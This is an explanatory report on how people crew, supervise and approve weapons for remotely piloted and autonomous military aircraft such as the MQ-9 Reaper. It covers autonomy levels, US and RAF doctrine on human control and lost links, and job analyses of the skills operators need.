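# The human role in autonomous air systems: teaming, operator skills and oversight in remotely piloted aviation

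## Remotely piloted aircraft, their crews and degrees of autonomy

A remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) has nobody aboard, and a crew flies it from a control station over a data link. Air forces have flown RPAs for three decades, mostly to watch the ground for hours at a time and sometimes to strike targets. The best-known type is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American propeller aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan that carries cameras, radar, missiles and bombs. RPAs are one kind of uncrewed aircraft, a class that includes any aircraft with nobody aboard, however much of the flying a computer does. Air forces are now buying uncrewed jets that largely fly themselves and take broad orders from one person, often a fighter pilot in another aircraft. Looking at how RPA crews already share work with machines helps clarify what that person's role is and whether their judgment still governs the use of force.

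### The system and its crew

*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of mainly civilian research, divides an uncrewed system into the vehicle, the ground control station, the link between them, and the human who manages the mission and interprets the data. The Reaper's station has two seats with screens and flight controls, and the pilot normally sits on the left. Many stations look little like cockpits. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015), a paper for the UN's civil aviation body, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues describe keyboards, trackballs and layered menus, and judge that most designs of the time could not have passed the certification rules for crewed aircraft. The link is either a direct radio signal, which typically reaches about 70 nautical miles for a Reaper, or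 a satellite connection for longer distances.

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator works the cameras and radar and guides the weapons, which for a laser-guided missile means holding a laser spot on the target until impact. The sensor operator also helps monitor the flying. *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the Air Force manual for Reaper crews, requires the sensor operator to tell the pilot about conflicting traffic, high ground or worsening weather, and to call for a go-around (an abandoned landing) when an approach drifts outside set limits.

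A third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, collects target information, coordinates with ground forces, command centres and airspace controllers, and makes sure the other two understand the mission's flow and tasks, according to *MICs provide vital support to Predator, Reaper mission*, an Air Combat Command article published during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The coordinator does not operate the flight controls or the camera.

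### One sortie

In *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, Clausen describes a sortie (a single flight by a single aircraft) from the period when the Air Force flew both the Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator. A launch and recovery crew at an overseas airfield takes off over the direct radio link, climbs, powers up the aircraft's satellite terminal and hands the aircraft to a second crew in the United States. The U.S. Air Force manual lists this handover as a critical phase of flight, along with landing and the final run of an attack. This caution seems justified, since Shively and colleagues note several accidents in which control passed between two stations with different settings.

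An air operations centre then tells the distant crew where to fly. While the pilot flies and the sensor operator tracks something on the ground, imagery analysts at another site watch the same live video. Clausen gives the example of analysts distinguishing a woman holding a child from a man with a gun. If troops need a strike, a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs aircraft against ground targets, radios the crew, who must positively identify the target before releasing a weapon. By then, several people in different places have helped interpret the video, but only the pilot and sensor operator are at the controls.

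A Reaper can stay up for 27 hours, or 34 in its extended-range version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. Crews work in shifts because no single crew can work that long, and they change over one seat at a time so that somebody is always watching the aircraft. At the end of the flight, the distant crew flies the aircraft back into radio range of the launch crew, which lands it.

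That last handover is disappearing. Launch crews were needed because the satellite link's delay ruled out landing by hand from another continent, as Munguia explains in *SLR*. The Air Force's solution was to have the autopilot take off and land while the distant crew supervises and can intervene. This greatly reduces the number of people deployed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite in ACE Push* reports 10 people for one exercise, compared with about 55 maintainers in earlier operations. The change also gives the distant crews a new duty, since most Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft, according to Munguia.

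Official descriptions of Reaper operations have also changed. The Air Force's fact sheet of January 2025 still described "remote split operations", the two-crew arrangement, as the primary way of flying the aircraft. A year later, Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) described a crew in the continental United States running the entire mission by satellite. The old term is still used. D'Urso (2026), in *GA-ASI Opens Remote Split Operation Facility to Remotely Fly MQ-9s for AFRICOM*, reports that the Reaper's manufacturer opened a site under that name in North Dakota on 30 October 2026, where company crews fly leased aircraft for US Africa Command.

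### Flying through a link

Part of the delay comes from the distance the signal travels. A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command travels some 72,000 kilometres to reach the aircraft, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The picture showing the result travels the same distance back, so the round trip takes roughly half a second, and processing adds more. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* gives 1.2 seconds for the outward leg alone, though this figure is uncertain.

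Delay in the control link can make a remotely piloted aircraft hard to fly by hand. Shively and colleagues report that lags as short as 50 milliseconds can noticeably degrade manual flying, and that a second or more makes it extremely difficult. The pilot sees the nose too low, pulls back on the stick, sees no response, pulls harder, and then gets both corrections at once. Pilots call the resulting swings pilot-induced oscillation. The solution is to have the aircraft make the fast corrections itself and to send it less time-critical instructions, such as a height to hold or a point to fly to. A good part of the automation in remotely piloted aircraft is therefore there because of the link delay.

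Remote pilots also lack physical cues available in an ordinary cockpit, where a change in engine note, a shudder or a smell of burning can reveal trouble before any gauge does. The control station is quiet and still, and the pilot relies on instruments and a camera view that is narrow and can mislead. A single lens gives poor depth cues, which matters most just before touchdown. If a movable camera points slightly off the expected direction, the aircraft can seem to be slewing sideways. A map that does not turn with the aircraft can also confuse the pilot, since a left turn may appear as a move to the right. As one precaution, the Air Force has the sensor operator select a different camera from the pilot's for takeoff and landing.

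Sometimes the link drops altogether, so crews load an "emergency mission", a set of waypoints (map points) that the aircraft will follow if it loses contact, and update it during the flight. Shively and colleagues pass on reports that pilots treat each command as if it might be the last they can send for some time. It may be unsafe, for example, to turn towards rising ground if safety depends on a second command to turn away. They also heard of pilots setting very long timers so that brief dropouts would not trigger the emergency mission. This evidence is anecdotal, but the long timers are a good early example of operators working around automation that interrupts them too often.

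### Automation, autonomy and the ten levels

Automation carries out a job that people have specified in advance. Autonomy is the capacity to choose between courses of action in pursuit of a goal, including in situations for which nobody specified the steps. The line between them is blurry, and different bodies draw it differently. A Reaper that loses its link and flies home along waypoints a pilot loaded is automated in the sense used here, even though nobody can reach it. The same Reaper is autonomous under the civil definition that Shively and colleagues reproduce, in which an autonomous operation is one "without pilot intervention in the management of the flight". An aircraft that was ordered to search a valley, worked out its own route and changed it when it detected a radar would be autonomous under both definitions.

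The usual scale for describing degrees of autonomy comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, who published it in 1978 in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles, which also have slow links. Its ten levels are paraphrased below.

| Level | Division of work between human and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
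| 3 | The computer works out options and suggests one, which the human may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks |
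| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report |

The scale works well for one decision at a time, but a whole Reaper has no single meaningful level. Its autopilot steers between waypoints without needing approval, which is around level 7, while a missile launches only when the pilot fires it, which is level 1, and an average would describe neither function. Shively and colleagues make the same point with more basic equipment: a stability system may need no pilot at all, waypoint navigation needs monitoring and occasional input, and someone has to select the landing gear.

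Even "navigation" does not have a single level. The computer does all the steering, but the pilot chose the route, so the level depends on which parts of the task are included. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly addressed this problem by rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The separation matters a good deal for weapons. Software might pick out objects in the video and label one of them a hostile vehicle, and a pilot might then decide entirely alone to fire. The decision would be at level 1, but it would rely on an analysis at a much higher level.

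### In the loop, on the loop

The policy terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" correspond to neighbouring rungs of the ladder. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves (level 5), as when control-station software proposes a new route around a storm and the pilot must accept it first. At level 6, with a human on the loop, the machine acts unless someone stops it. The Reaper's automatic landing is a fair example, since the autopilot flies the approach while the crew watches and can break it off. US policy on autonomous weapons draws a similar distinction.

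A person on the loop is useful only to the extent that they can notice a problem and act in time. Under the U.S. Air Force manual, commanders may authorise suitably equipped Reapers to land automatically with cloud down to the ground and zero visibility. The crew still supervises, but the cameras will show fog, so they can check the automation only against their instruments. If the link is lost, they cannot intervene.

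In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation handles the moment-to-moment work. Examples include watching an autopilot land and most of a Reaper pilot's time on station. The aircraft circles, and at least once an hour the crew checks fuel, oil, electrical power, the engine, the data link and the emergency mission.

Situation awareness, in the standard account by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three parts: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A crew needs all three when an engine fails. In August 2025 a pilot and a sensor operator in South Dakota were flying a Reaper over the Middle East, on a 19-hour mission, when a damaged wire shut down its fuel system. In *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, White (2026) describes two failed attempts to restart the engine, nearly ten minutes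 of unpowered flight and a forced landing that buckled the landing gear. A crew in that position has to notice the loss of power, work out that the fault is in the aircraft and not in the display, and judge how far the aircraft will glide. The investigators concluded that this crew could not have saved the aircraft, so awareness does not guarantee a good outcome.

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that the current tasks take up. The Reaper manual's staffing rules give a rough measure of it. Above 2,000 feet and outside the critical phases of flight, one pilot may mind the aircraft with the other seat empty. Below that height, both seats normally need a qualified person, and the crew should avoid all non-essential tasks. Too little workload is also a hazard. Shively and colleagues warn that people are bad at long, dull monitoring and may have to switch abruptly from near-boredom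 to making rapid decisions.

### Three ways to work an aircraft

A remote pilot flying by hand must continuously correct attitude, height and speed while watching a delayed image and without feeling the aircraft move. Even a few seconds of inattention can matter, so the pilot has little capacity for other tasks.

A pilot who flies the aircraft by setting waypoints must plan the route, check that the aircraft and the link are working as expected, and step in if either is not. The plan must also cover a lost link, because the aircraft will then follow the last instructions the pilot loaded.

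A person giving a task to an autonomous wingman, such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the US Air Force is now flight-testing, must state the goal and its limits clearly enough for the aircraft to choose how to meet them. They must then judge, often while flying their own jet, whether the aircraft's choices still serve the purpose. They must also reserve any decision they do not mean to delegate, above all the decision to fire.

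## How air forces describe the human role in their doctrine

Air forces were planning for uncrewed wingmen under human direction well before they had any. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), a 25-year plan for remotely piloted aircraft, describes one pilot directing several aircraft. The service's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) covers how airmen and autonomous systems should share work. It came from the office of the chief scientist, then Mica Endsley, the engineer who developed the three-part account of situation awareness. A second volume of the same title (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) covers how to build such systems. In Britain, the RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024) covers uncrewed aircraft that the service wants to fly routinely alongside crewed ones by 2030.

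Strictly speaking, doctrine is the set of principles that a force teaches its members to fight by. Of the American papers, only the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) belongs to the doctrine series. The planners of 2014 called their work "a visionary document", and both volumes of *Autonomous Horizons* carry a notice that their views are not necessarily official policy. The RAF strategy is largely about what to buy and by when, and the RAF had not yet settled the budget. These papers are good evidence of what air forces intend but poor evidence of how people work with autonomous aircraft, since almost nobody was doing so when they came out.

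The three most detailed papers compare as follows.

| | U.S. Air Force, 2014 | U.S. Air Force, 2015 | RAF, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | A pilot, acting like a flight lead | The airman | A commander or supervisor, possibly remote |
| Who allocates tasks | The pilot, though software may share out tasks within a swarm | Usually the airman, who can hand tasks over and take them back | The operator assigns tasks, and the aircraft work out how to do them |
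| Who approves weapon release | Left open for the long term | A person | Not stated |
| What happens if the link fails | The aircraft may continue its mission | The aircraft may act alone, but only against targets a person has already selected | The aircraft must still function, with no rule given for weapons |

### Goals and tasks

A flight lead is the pilot who commands a small formation, giving each wingman a job and leaving the flying to them. In 2014, U.S. Air Force planners wanted one pilot to direct uncrewed aircraft in the same way, in formations of up to four, and they specified that "controlling" an aircraft did not have to mean flying it. The uncrewed aircraft would scout, jam radars, attack air defences or carry extra weapons.

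Their near-term plans were much more modest. A single crew could handle several aircraft only if the airspace was safe, no weapons would be fired, the targets could not move, and the job did not involve watching people. These conditions rule out most of what made Reapers useful in Iraq and Afghanistan, but allow photographing fixed sites and the long flights to and from a target area, which can tie up a crew for hours.

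Broad orders can also leave the operator less aware of what the system is doing, a drawback that the comparison with a flight lead tends to obscure. The 2015 U.S. Air Force report describes four grades of control: operating the system by hand, programming each step, calling a pre-set sequence from a playbook, and stating a goal. Workload should generally fall as the orders get broader. But people who line up several tasks in advance tend to lose track of the system, so Endsley's office advised designers to avoid long task queues and involve the airman at each step. A fighter pilot with three uncrewed wingmen would probably struggle to follow that advice while flying the jet. The 2014 planners' solution was to have the wingmen report their position, status and emergencies to the flight lead, by sound or on a display, much as human wingmen do.

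The 2015 report is also the most explicit about who hands work to whom. Under what it calls flexible autonomy, control of a task or a whole aircraft can pass between the airman and the software during a flight, and the airman usually decides when. A pilot might hand over a search because they have come to trust the software on that kind of task, because its results are easy to check, or because a mistake would do little harm. If the situation changes, the pilot takes the search back. This requires both the airman and the software to keep track of who is doing what.

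Zacharias and colleagues give an example of how this might look on a screen. The operator picks a "play" and a type of vehicle by mouse or touch. The software then generates plans and shows a proposed vehicle and route on a map, and a separate table lists the plays in progress. The operator decides what needs doing, but gets much more help choosing a vehicle for it than a flight lead normally gets.

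The RAF has moved away from describing the human as a flight lead. Its strategy lists "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft under the command of a crewed one, as an outdated term. The RAF expects "remote mission operators", whom it also calls commanders or supervisors, to direct a growing number of aircraft. Those aircraft would carry out their tasks "without continuous human control" and restore lost capabilities within their own network. Uncrewed aircraft still support crewed ones, though. The RAF says the job of StormShroud, the first of these uncrewed aircraft to enter service, is to blind enemy radars in support of F-35B and Typhoon pilots.

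Under the British strategy, supervisors may have to do all their training with a given type of aircraft in simulators, depending on how far the RAF certifies that type for flight. Their first time directing the real aircraft could then be in a war.

The following descriptions use similar language but give less detail, and none specifies who commands what. The Royal Australian Air Force has described its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, as a pathfinder for human-machine teams. The Atlantic Council (2023) observed that the Franco-German-Spanish and British-Italian-Japanese combat air programmes both stress human-machine teaming. *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Air University's short official introduction to the American doctrine note, describes AI as helping airmen make better decisions on everything from logistics to guiding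 Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

### Why keep a person at all

In a 2015 U.S. Air Force report, Endsley's office argued that more complex hardware has more ways to fail, more complex software has more bugs, and war against a capable enemy produces situations that the designers never considered. The report credits people with keeping the overall mission in view, adapting to novelty and being harder for an enemy to predict. It also assigns them coordination with other forces.

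A US National Academies committee, chaired by Endsley and working for the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, later came to much the same view. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the committee's report, predicts that for a long time AI will be unable to handle many complicated or new situations on its own, so people will have to manage it carefully. AI has improved a great deal since then, which weakens the part of this argument that rests on brittle software. The part about a clever enemy holds up better, because an opponent can study whatever software an air force fields and look for ways to fool it.

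The work left to the person is often work that people do badly. According to the 2015 report, attention can start to slip after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. People monitoring a system are then slow to notice that something has gone wrong and slow to work out what. The report also warns against automating whatever is easy to automate, because this leaves the airman with a disjointed set of tasks.

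People combine software's recommendations with their own reading of the situation, which takes extra time and makes a bad decision more likely when the advice is bad. Endsley's office preferred software that critiques a plan after a person has made one. For instance, a pilot would choose a route, and the computer would simulate it and point out a dead end.

Air Force experimenters have since reversed the order, using software to generate courses of action for human battle managers in battle-management trials described by SIGNAL Media. This could still work well if the suggestions are good enough, since the 2015 warning was about imperfect aids, but the person's main contribution becomes spotting bad suggestions.

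### Approving weapons

The U.S. Air Force's 2014 and 2015 papers differ more on weapons than one would expect, given that they were published only sixteen months apart. The 2014 paper says it is technically possible that autonomous systems will one day select and attack targets independently, but that the Pentagon would first have to address the legal, moral and ethical concerns. The 2015 paper calls human decision-making on the use of force "a fundamental requirement", in line with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

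Speed was one of the 2014 planners' main arguments for autonomy in combat. They pointed out that many modern fighters are unstable by design and that no pilot could react fast enough to keep one in the air, so a computer moves the control surfaces. They thought autonomy could also help with combat decisions that must be made too quickly for people. This analogy seems weak for the decision to fire. Engineers can test whether a computer keeps an aircraft stable because that problem has a known right answer, but whether a vehicle is a lawful target depends on context that may not be in the sensor data.

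Endsley told Air & Space Forces Magazine about a simpler arrangement for the nearer future, in which an uncrewed escort would carry extra weapons and the human flight leader would aim them using the sensors on his own jet. According to a later article in the magazine on the Air Force's plans for autonomous teaming aircraft, people are "on the loop" in these operations, and flight leads or mission commanders verify and consent to any use of weapons.

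In December 2024, the service's own leaders were insisting that they still need a human in the loop, according to *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower* (Gordon, 2024). This is compatible with the position above if the two refer to different functions. The wingman can manoeuvre unless somebody stops it, but it needs somebody's approval to fire.

Human consent can still involve little independent judgment. The 2014 planners wanted software to search sensor data and nominate possible targets, and the RAF wants automatic target recognition aboard the aircraft. A flight lead who approves a target found by software is relying on the software to have identified it correctly. The 2015 report repeats the Pentagon's requirement that weapon interfaces be readily understandable to trained operators, but none of these papers specifies what the flight lead must see before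 agreeing or how long the decision should take.

The RAF strategy contains nothing on who approves a weapon. Its foreword lists the "debate on ethical and legal employment" among the questions still to resolve. Wider British policy promises "context appropriate human involvement" in the use of force, but the campaigning charity UNA-UK argues that the phrase could mean almost anything.

### When the link fails

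When a Reaper loses contact with its operators, it falls back on a preloaded emergency mission. Under the 2014 U.S. Air Force plan, future aircraft would instead continue their original mission, navigating without GPS if necessary. If a fault develops while no human is in contact, the aircraft should run through the emergency checklist as a pilot would. Another station or a nearby crewed aircraft could also take command if it had the right credentials.

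The same planners wanted the aircraft to notify its pilot of any fault that calls for a decision to return to base, which it cannot do while the link is down. They suggested that aircraft in hostile airspace could send data in short timed bursts, which would also make them harder to detect, but if a burst never arrives, the aircraft has to decide by itself.

A U.S. Air Force report from Endsley's office lists a few situations in which a system may act without being asked, including lost communications, an unconscious pilot, an imminent collision, and an attack too fast for a human to respond to. The report adds that the person should always be able to override the system in such cases, which is sensible for a pilot in a cockpit but impossible for a remote operator whose link is broken.

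According to the 2015 report, if an uncrewed aircraft loses contact, the Pentagon allows its semi-autonomous weapons to engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. This keeps a human decision behind every attack, but that decision may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. For example, a pilot might approve a strike on a radar, then lose the link before a bus pulls up beside it. Nobody could then call off the strike, and the rule as quoted does not require the aircraft to abort it.

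The RAF expects its autonomous aircraft to work in "disaggregated, disconnected and degraded environments" and is willing to lose many of them. Losing an aircraft from the cheapest tier would not change how the service fights. Such an aircraft has little reason to return home when its link fails, so it becomes more important to specify what it may do instead, which the strategy does not do. This is probably the most serious gap in the British document, since jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

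### Teammate or tool

The American papers describe AI and autonomous systems as both tools and teammates. In her opening letter to the 2015 U.S. Air Force report, Endsley writes of "creating tools" for airmen, and the summary that follows calls for systems that can be "an effective teammate". The National Academies committee likewise describes AI as a tool that must work well as a teammate. The committee traces the idea of AI as a teammate back at least to work by Taylor and Reising in 1995.

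The National Academies report defines a human-AI team broadly, as any group of people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. This definition, taken from earlier research, might already include a crew supervising a Reaper's automatic landing, so it is little help to a designer deciding what to build.

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set a more demanding standard in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). They argued that team members must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, the shared knowledge that lets them coordinate without explaining everything. A wingman that met this standard would notice that its lead had turned for home early and infer that its own task had probably changed. Klein and colleagues meant the list partly as a warning, because automation without these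 abilities can disrupt a team's coordination.

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned the goal of making robots into teammates. Drawing on research into what makes a good teammate in human teams, they argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. People who expect a teammate and get a robot may find it untrustworthy and reject it, so Groom and Nass thought designers should look for other ways to organise people and robots.

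Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. In his view, calling an automated system a teammate encourages designers to imitate people instead of giving users better controls, and it blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong.

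The teammate idea is hardest to apply to shared goals. The 2015 report gives the example of a pilot who wants to abandon a landing while the automation is still trying to land. These two simple goals conflict, and a clear display would reveal the conflict. Quandt's review of the National Academies report, *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, gives a harder example, in which soldiers are to secure a position after pilots destroy a target there. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups should change their aims, even though each could keep following its original orders. The committee admitted that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear".

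Some of the dispute is only about words. Klein and Shneiderman would both want a wingman to be predictable, to accept new orders and to show what it is about to do. The 2015 report's advice to make a system's goals, assumptions and next actions visible fits both views.

One difference between treating an aircraft as a teammate and treating it as a tool is whether it should assess the person. The U.S. Air Force report suggests that the autonomy may need to assess the airman as the airman assesses it, and that sensors measuring a pilot's physiology could help it decide when to act on its own. The report also calls for the system to model how the airman sees the battle. Zacharias and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a figure in which two teammates' models of each other regress without end, because each teammate's model of the other has to include the other's model of them. A designer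 who thinks of the aircraft as a tool would leave this out, on the grounds that pilots should not have to wonder how the aircraft is currently assessing them.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system suggests that a machine can sometimes rescue a person without a model of that person's state. The system projects the aircraft's path, takes over at the last possible moment if the jet is about to hit the ground, and then returns control with the wings level. It does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken.

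Designers must also decide whether an autonomous wingman may propose changes to the plan. Klein and colleagues wanted machines that can negotiate goals, so a wingman short of fuel might suggest swapping tasks with another aircraft. A wingman designed as a tool would show the predicted shortfall and leave the decision to the pilot. Negotiation saves the pilot some work when the proposal is good, but the tool design makes it easier to establish afterwards who decided what. The American papers that require human consent for weapons use in effect follow the tool design for weapons. Under these papers, an autonomous wingman may not fire in self-defence without asking, although a human wingman may.

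## What job analyses say operators must know and do

Personnel psychologists use job analysis to find out what a job requires, usually so that an employer can select or train people for it. They list the job's tasks and ask experts, mostly people who do or supervise the work, how important and how frequent each task is. The experts then judge which knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics (KSAOs) each task needs. Job analyses are a better guide than doctrine to the current work of Predator and Reaper crews, but not to future work, because they describe what crews already do rather than what air forces hope a person will contribute.

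*Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* defines knowledge as what people learn through formal or informal teaching, and a skill as the capacity to carry out a task, built through teaching, practice or both. The review treats abilities and other characteristics as innate. In most of these studies, abilities are capacities such as spatial reasoning and attention, and other characteristics are temperament, motives and beliefs.

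### From a task to its requirements

The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR first mapped everything that operators of uncrewed aircraft do on the job, then derived a competency profile from that map.

*Identifying Best Bet Entry-Level Selection Measures* (Paullin, Ingerick and colleagues, 2011) describes a typical shift, drawing on several experienced pilots and sensor operators. Hours can pass with little happening. Then friendly troops come under fire, and a controller on the ground, who may be quite emotional, calls for help while other units, aircraft and commanders start talking by radio and chat. If the attackers drive away and the crew has to follow their vehicle, the sensor operator keeps the camera on it. The camera cannot see directly beneath the aircraft, so the sensor operator must also think ahead and tell the pilot where the aircraft needs to be. The pilot positions the aircraft,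 watches for other traffic and asks air traffic control for restricted airspace, which may have to change as the vehicle moves.

Experts would probably rate this task near the top for importance, and the crews said such sudden changes of pace were fairly common. The illustrative breakdown below uses Paullin and colleagues' labels for skills, abilities and characteristics.

| What the crew must do | Requirement | Kind |
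|---|---|---|
| Avoid the camera's blind spot and stay in permitted airspace | Sensor limits, airspace rules | Knowledge |
| Judge whether they may fire, and who else the weapon would hurt | Rules of engagement, law of war, weapons effects | Knowledge |
| Match the flight path to the camera's needs | Teamwork | Skill |
| Follow the controller's calls while watching the vehicle | Oral comprehension, time sharing | Ability |
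| Picture where the aircraft and vehicle will be in a minute | Spatial orientation, visualization | Ability |
| Hold the camera on the vehicle | Control precision | Ability |
| Keep working calmly through a frightened voice on the radio | Self-control | Other characteristic |
| Warn the pilot, who outranks the sensor operator, of a bad position | Assertiveness | Other characteristic |

A person could manage each row of the table separately and still fail at the task, because the crew has to do all of it at once. The crews stressed that they must notice when they are becoming overloaded and speak up so that someone else can take over part of the work.

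### A small and closely connected literature

Howse, in *Knowledge, Skills, Abilities, and Other Characteristics for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pilots* (2011), searched more than 200 publications and found only eight that listed KSAOs for remotely piloted aircraft crews. The earliest attempt was made at a US Army research institute in 1979. Howse found methodological problems in most of the work and called only three studies rigorous and systematic.

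Paullin and colleagues, working for the US Air Force's personnel centre, gathered requirements from earlier studies of remotely piloted and crewed aircraft instead of running a new job analysis. They restated these requirements in the terms of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which gave them 10 skills, 25 abilities and 12 "work styles", or personality traits. Seventeen named experts then commented on the list over several rounds, and the team cut it to 29 items and finally to 21. The team was less likely to keep anything the Air Force could easily teach, because the list was meant for choosing beginners.

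This is a sensible way to organize a scattered literature, but it can only be as good as the task analyses it relies on. Paullin and colleagues noted that the Air Force's analyses of Predator crews had small samples and did not set out detailed requirements. The Air Force also restricts those analyses to government agencies and their contractors, and does not release its lists of "mission essential competencies" for general distribution. Outside readers can therefore see which attributes the experts chose, but often not the task ratings that would justify the choice.

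The studies also share contributors. Paullin's seventeen experts included Howse, as well as Wayne Chappelle and Raymond King, two Air Force psychologists who were producing their own attribute lists. Thomas Carretta, another of the seventeen, later helped write *Selection of UAS Personnel (SUPer) Phase I Report* (Williams, Carretta and colleagues, 2014), a joint Army, Navy and Air Force review whose nine main sources included Paullin's and Chappelle's lists. These publications mostly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them.

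### What the experts put first

Twelve of Paullin's final 21 items are abilities, including working memory, spatial orientation, selective attention, and understanding and giving spoken information. Three are skills (critical thinking, judgment and decision making, and teamwork), and six are traits such as decisiveness, self-control and stress tolerance. Paullin and colleagues did not rank the items.

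Five experts rated the 115 attributes on Williams and colleagues' list from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Task prioritization had the highest average, at 4.8. Conscientiousness, managing stress, oral comprehension, spatial orientation and time sharing (switching between sources of information) all averaged 4.6. Control precision, the attribute closest to stick skill, averaged 3.8. With only five raters, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.2, so the order of the top few means very little. The one-point gap between task prioritization and control precision is more likely to reflect a real difference.

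Older rankings agree less well. In the joint-service comparison of sources, spatial orientation ranks seventh in an Army study from 2000 and 56th in a 2007 study by Bruskiewicz and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because the 2007 study included many personality traits and team skills alongside the abilities, and rankings like these depend heavily on which items the experts are given.

Situation awareness is missing from both final lists, even though crews often bring it up. Williams and colleagues removed it despite high ratings because it is hard to measure in applicants and usually develops with training. Paullin and colleagues reasoned similarly, citing a study of F-15 pilots in which flying experience best predicted how peers and supervisors rated a pilot's situation awareness. Recruits may already have the attention and memory that support situation awareness, but they need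 training to understand what is happening in a battle. It therefore makes sense to leave situation awareness off a list used for selection, though omitting it from a training syllabus would be a serious mistake.

These lists include little knowledge for the same reason. Williams and colleagues excluded items such as communications procedures because nobody would expect a new trainee to know them. Course descriptions fill some of the gap. Around 2011, Predator pilots took a fundamentals course with 135 hours of classroom teaching on subjects including rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire), weapons, radars and sensors. Another course, lasting two weeks, taught them how air and ground forces request and coordinate strikes. Sensor operators spent about 20 training days on subjects such as imagery analysis, mapping, missile systems and targeting.

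The studies also disagree about what counts as innate. Paullin and colleagues kept judgment and decision making among the qualities to look for in recruits. Chappelle's team removed decision-making from its list of pilot attributes because it considered it a product of training, but kept "decisiveness". Expert opinion alone does not settle whether an air force should select for good judgment or teach it, which is an important question for anyone who will approve the use of weapons.

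### Pilots and sensor operators

*Important and Critical Psychological Attributes of USAF MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper* (Chappelle, McDonald and McMillan, 2011) examines what an RPA pilot needs before training starts. The researchers interviewed 82 experts, including commanders, pilots, sensor operators, mission intelligence coordinators and flight surgeons. They merged the 130 attributes from the interviews and sorted them into four groups: thinking, intrapersonal traits, dealings with other people, and motivation. Fifteen people then rated the merged attributes on a scale with a maximum of 5. The researchers called attributes averaging 4.5 or more "critical" and those averaging 4.0 to 4.4 "important".

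The experts considered it critical that pilots could watch and listen to several sources at once, build a spatial picture from flat images and remember information they had already received. They also wanted pilots who stay composed under pressure and keep working through boredom. They considered it critical to be reliable and self-disciplined, but important rather than critical to be methodical and highly organized. The researchers thought this difference might reflect how much of the flying the software does. Pilots had to be comfortable in a confined space with changing crewmates, but they did not have to be outgoing.

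A companion study of sensor operators, *Psychological Attributes Critical to the Performance of MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper* (Chappelle, McDonald and King, 2010), lists 21 attributes, and its mental requirements are almost the same as those for pilots. None of Paullin's experts saw a significant difference in the basic attributes the two jobs require either. This is plausible, since pilots and sensor operators share a control station and much of the work. But 47 of the 69 participants in the sensor operator study were pilots and only 16 were sensor operators, and all 13 people who checked the final list were pilots, so the list may well reflect what pilots want in a sensor operator.

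The clearest differences concern rank, since sensor operators are enlisted and pilots are officers. The sensor operators' list includes assertiveness, meaning that they voice concerns as events unfold. The pilots' list includes being receptive and approachable, and most of the experts said the sensor operator is the person who most needs the pilot to be that way. The Air Force had begun training the two together after operational units asked for help with sensor operators' "guardedness" around officers. This matters for the use of force because a sensor operator who doubts that the person on the screen is the right target can stop a mistake only by telling a pilot who listens.

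Both studies also cover moral motivation. The experts distinguished a desire to save lives from an interest in killing, and linked the first to pilots who identified targets carefully and did not rush to fire. They also said that people whose beliefs conflict with releasing weapons often struggled in strike operations. According to the sensor operator study, second-guessing oneself at a critical moment could make a mission fail. Strike squadrons need people who are willing to fire, but hesitation sometimes comes from a good reason to doubt the target, and selecting for certainty could lose some of the restraint that the experts valued.

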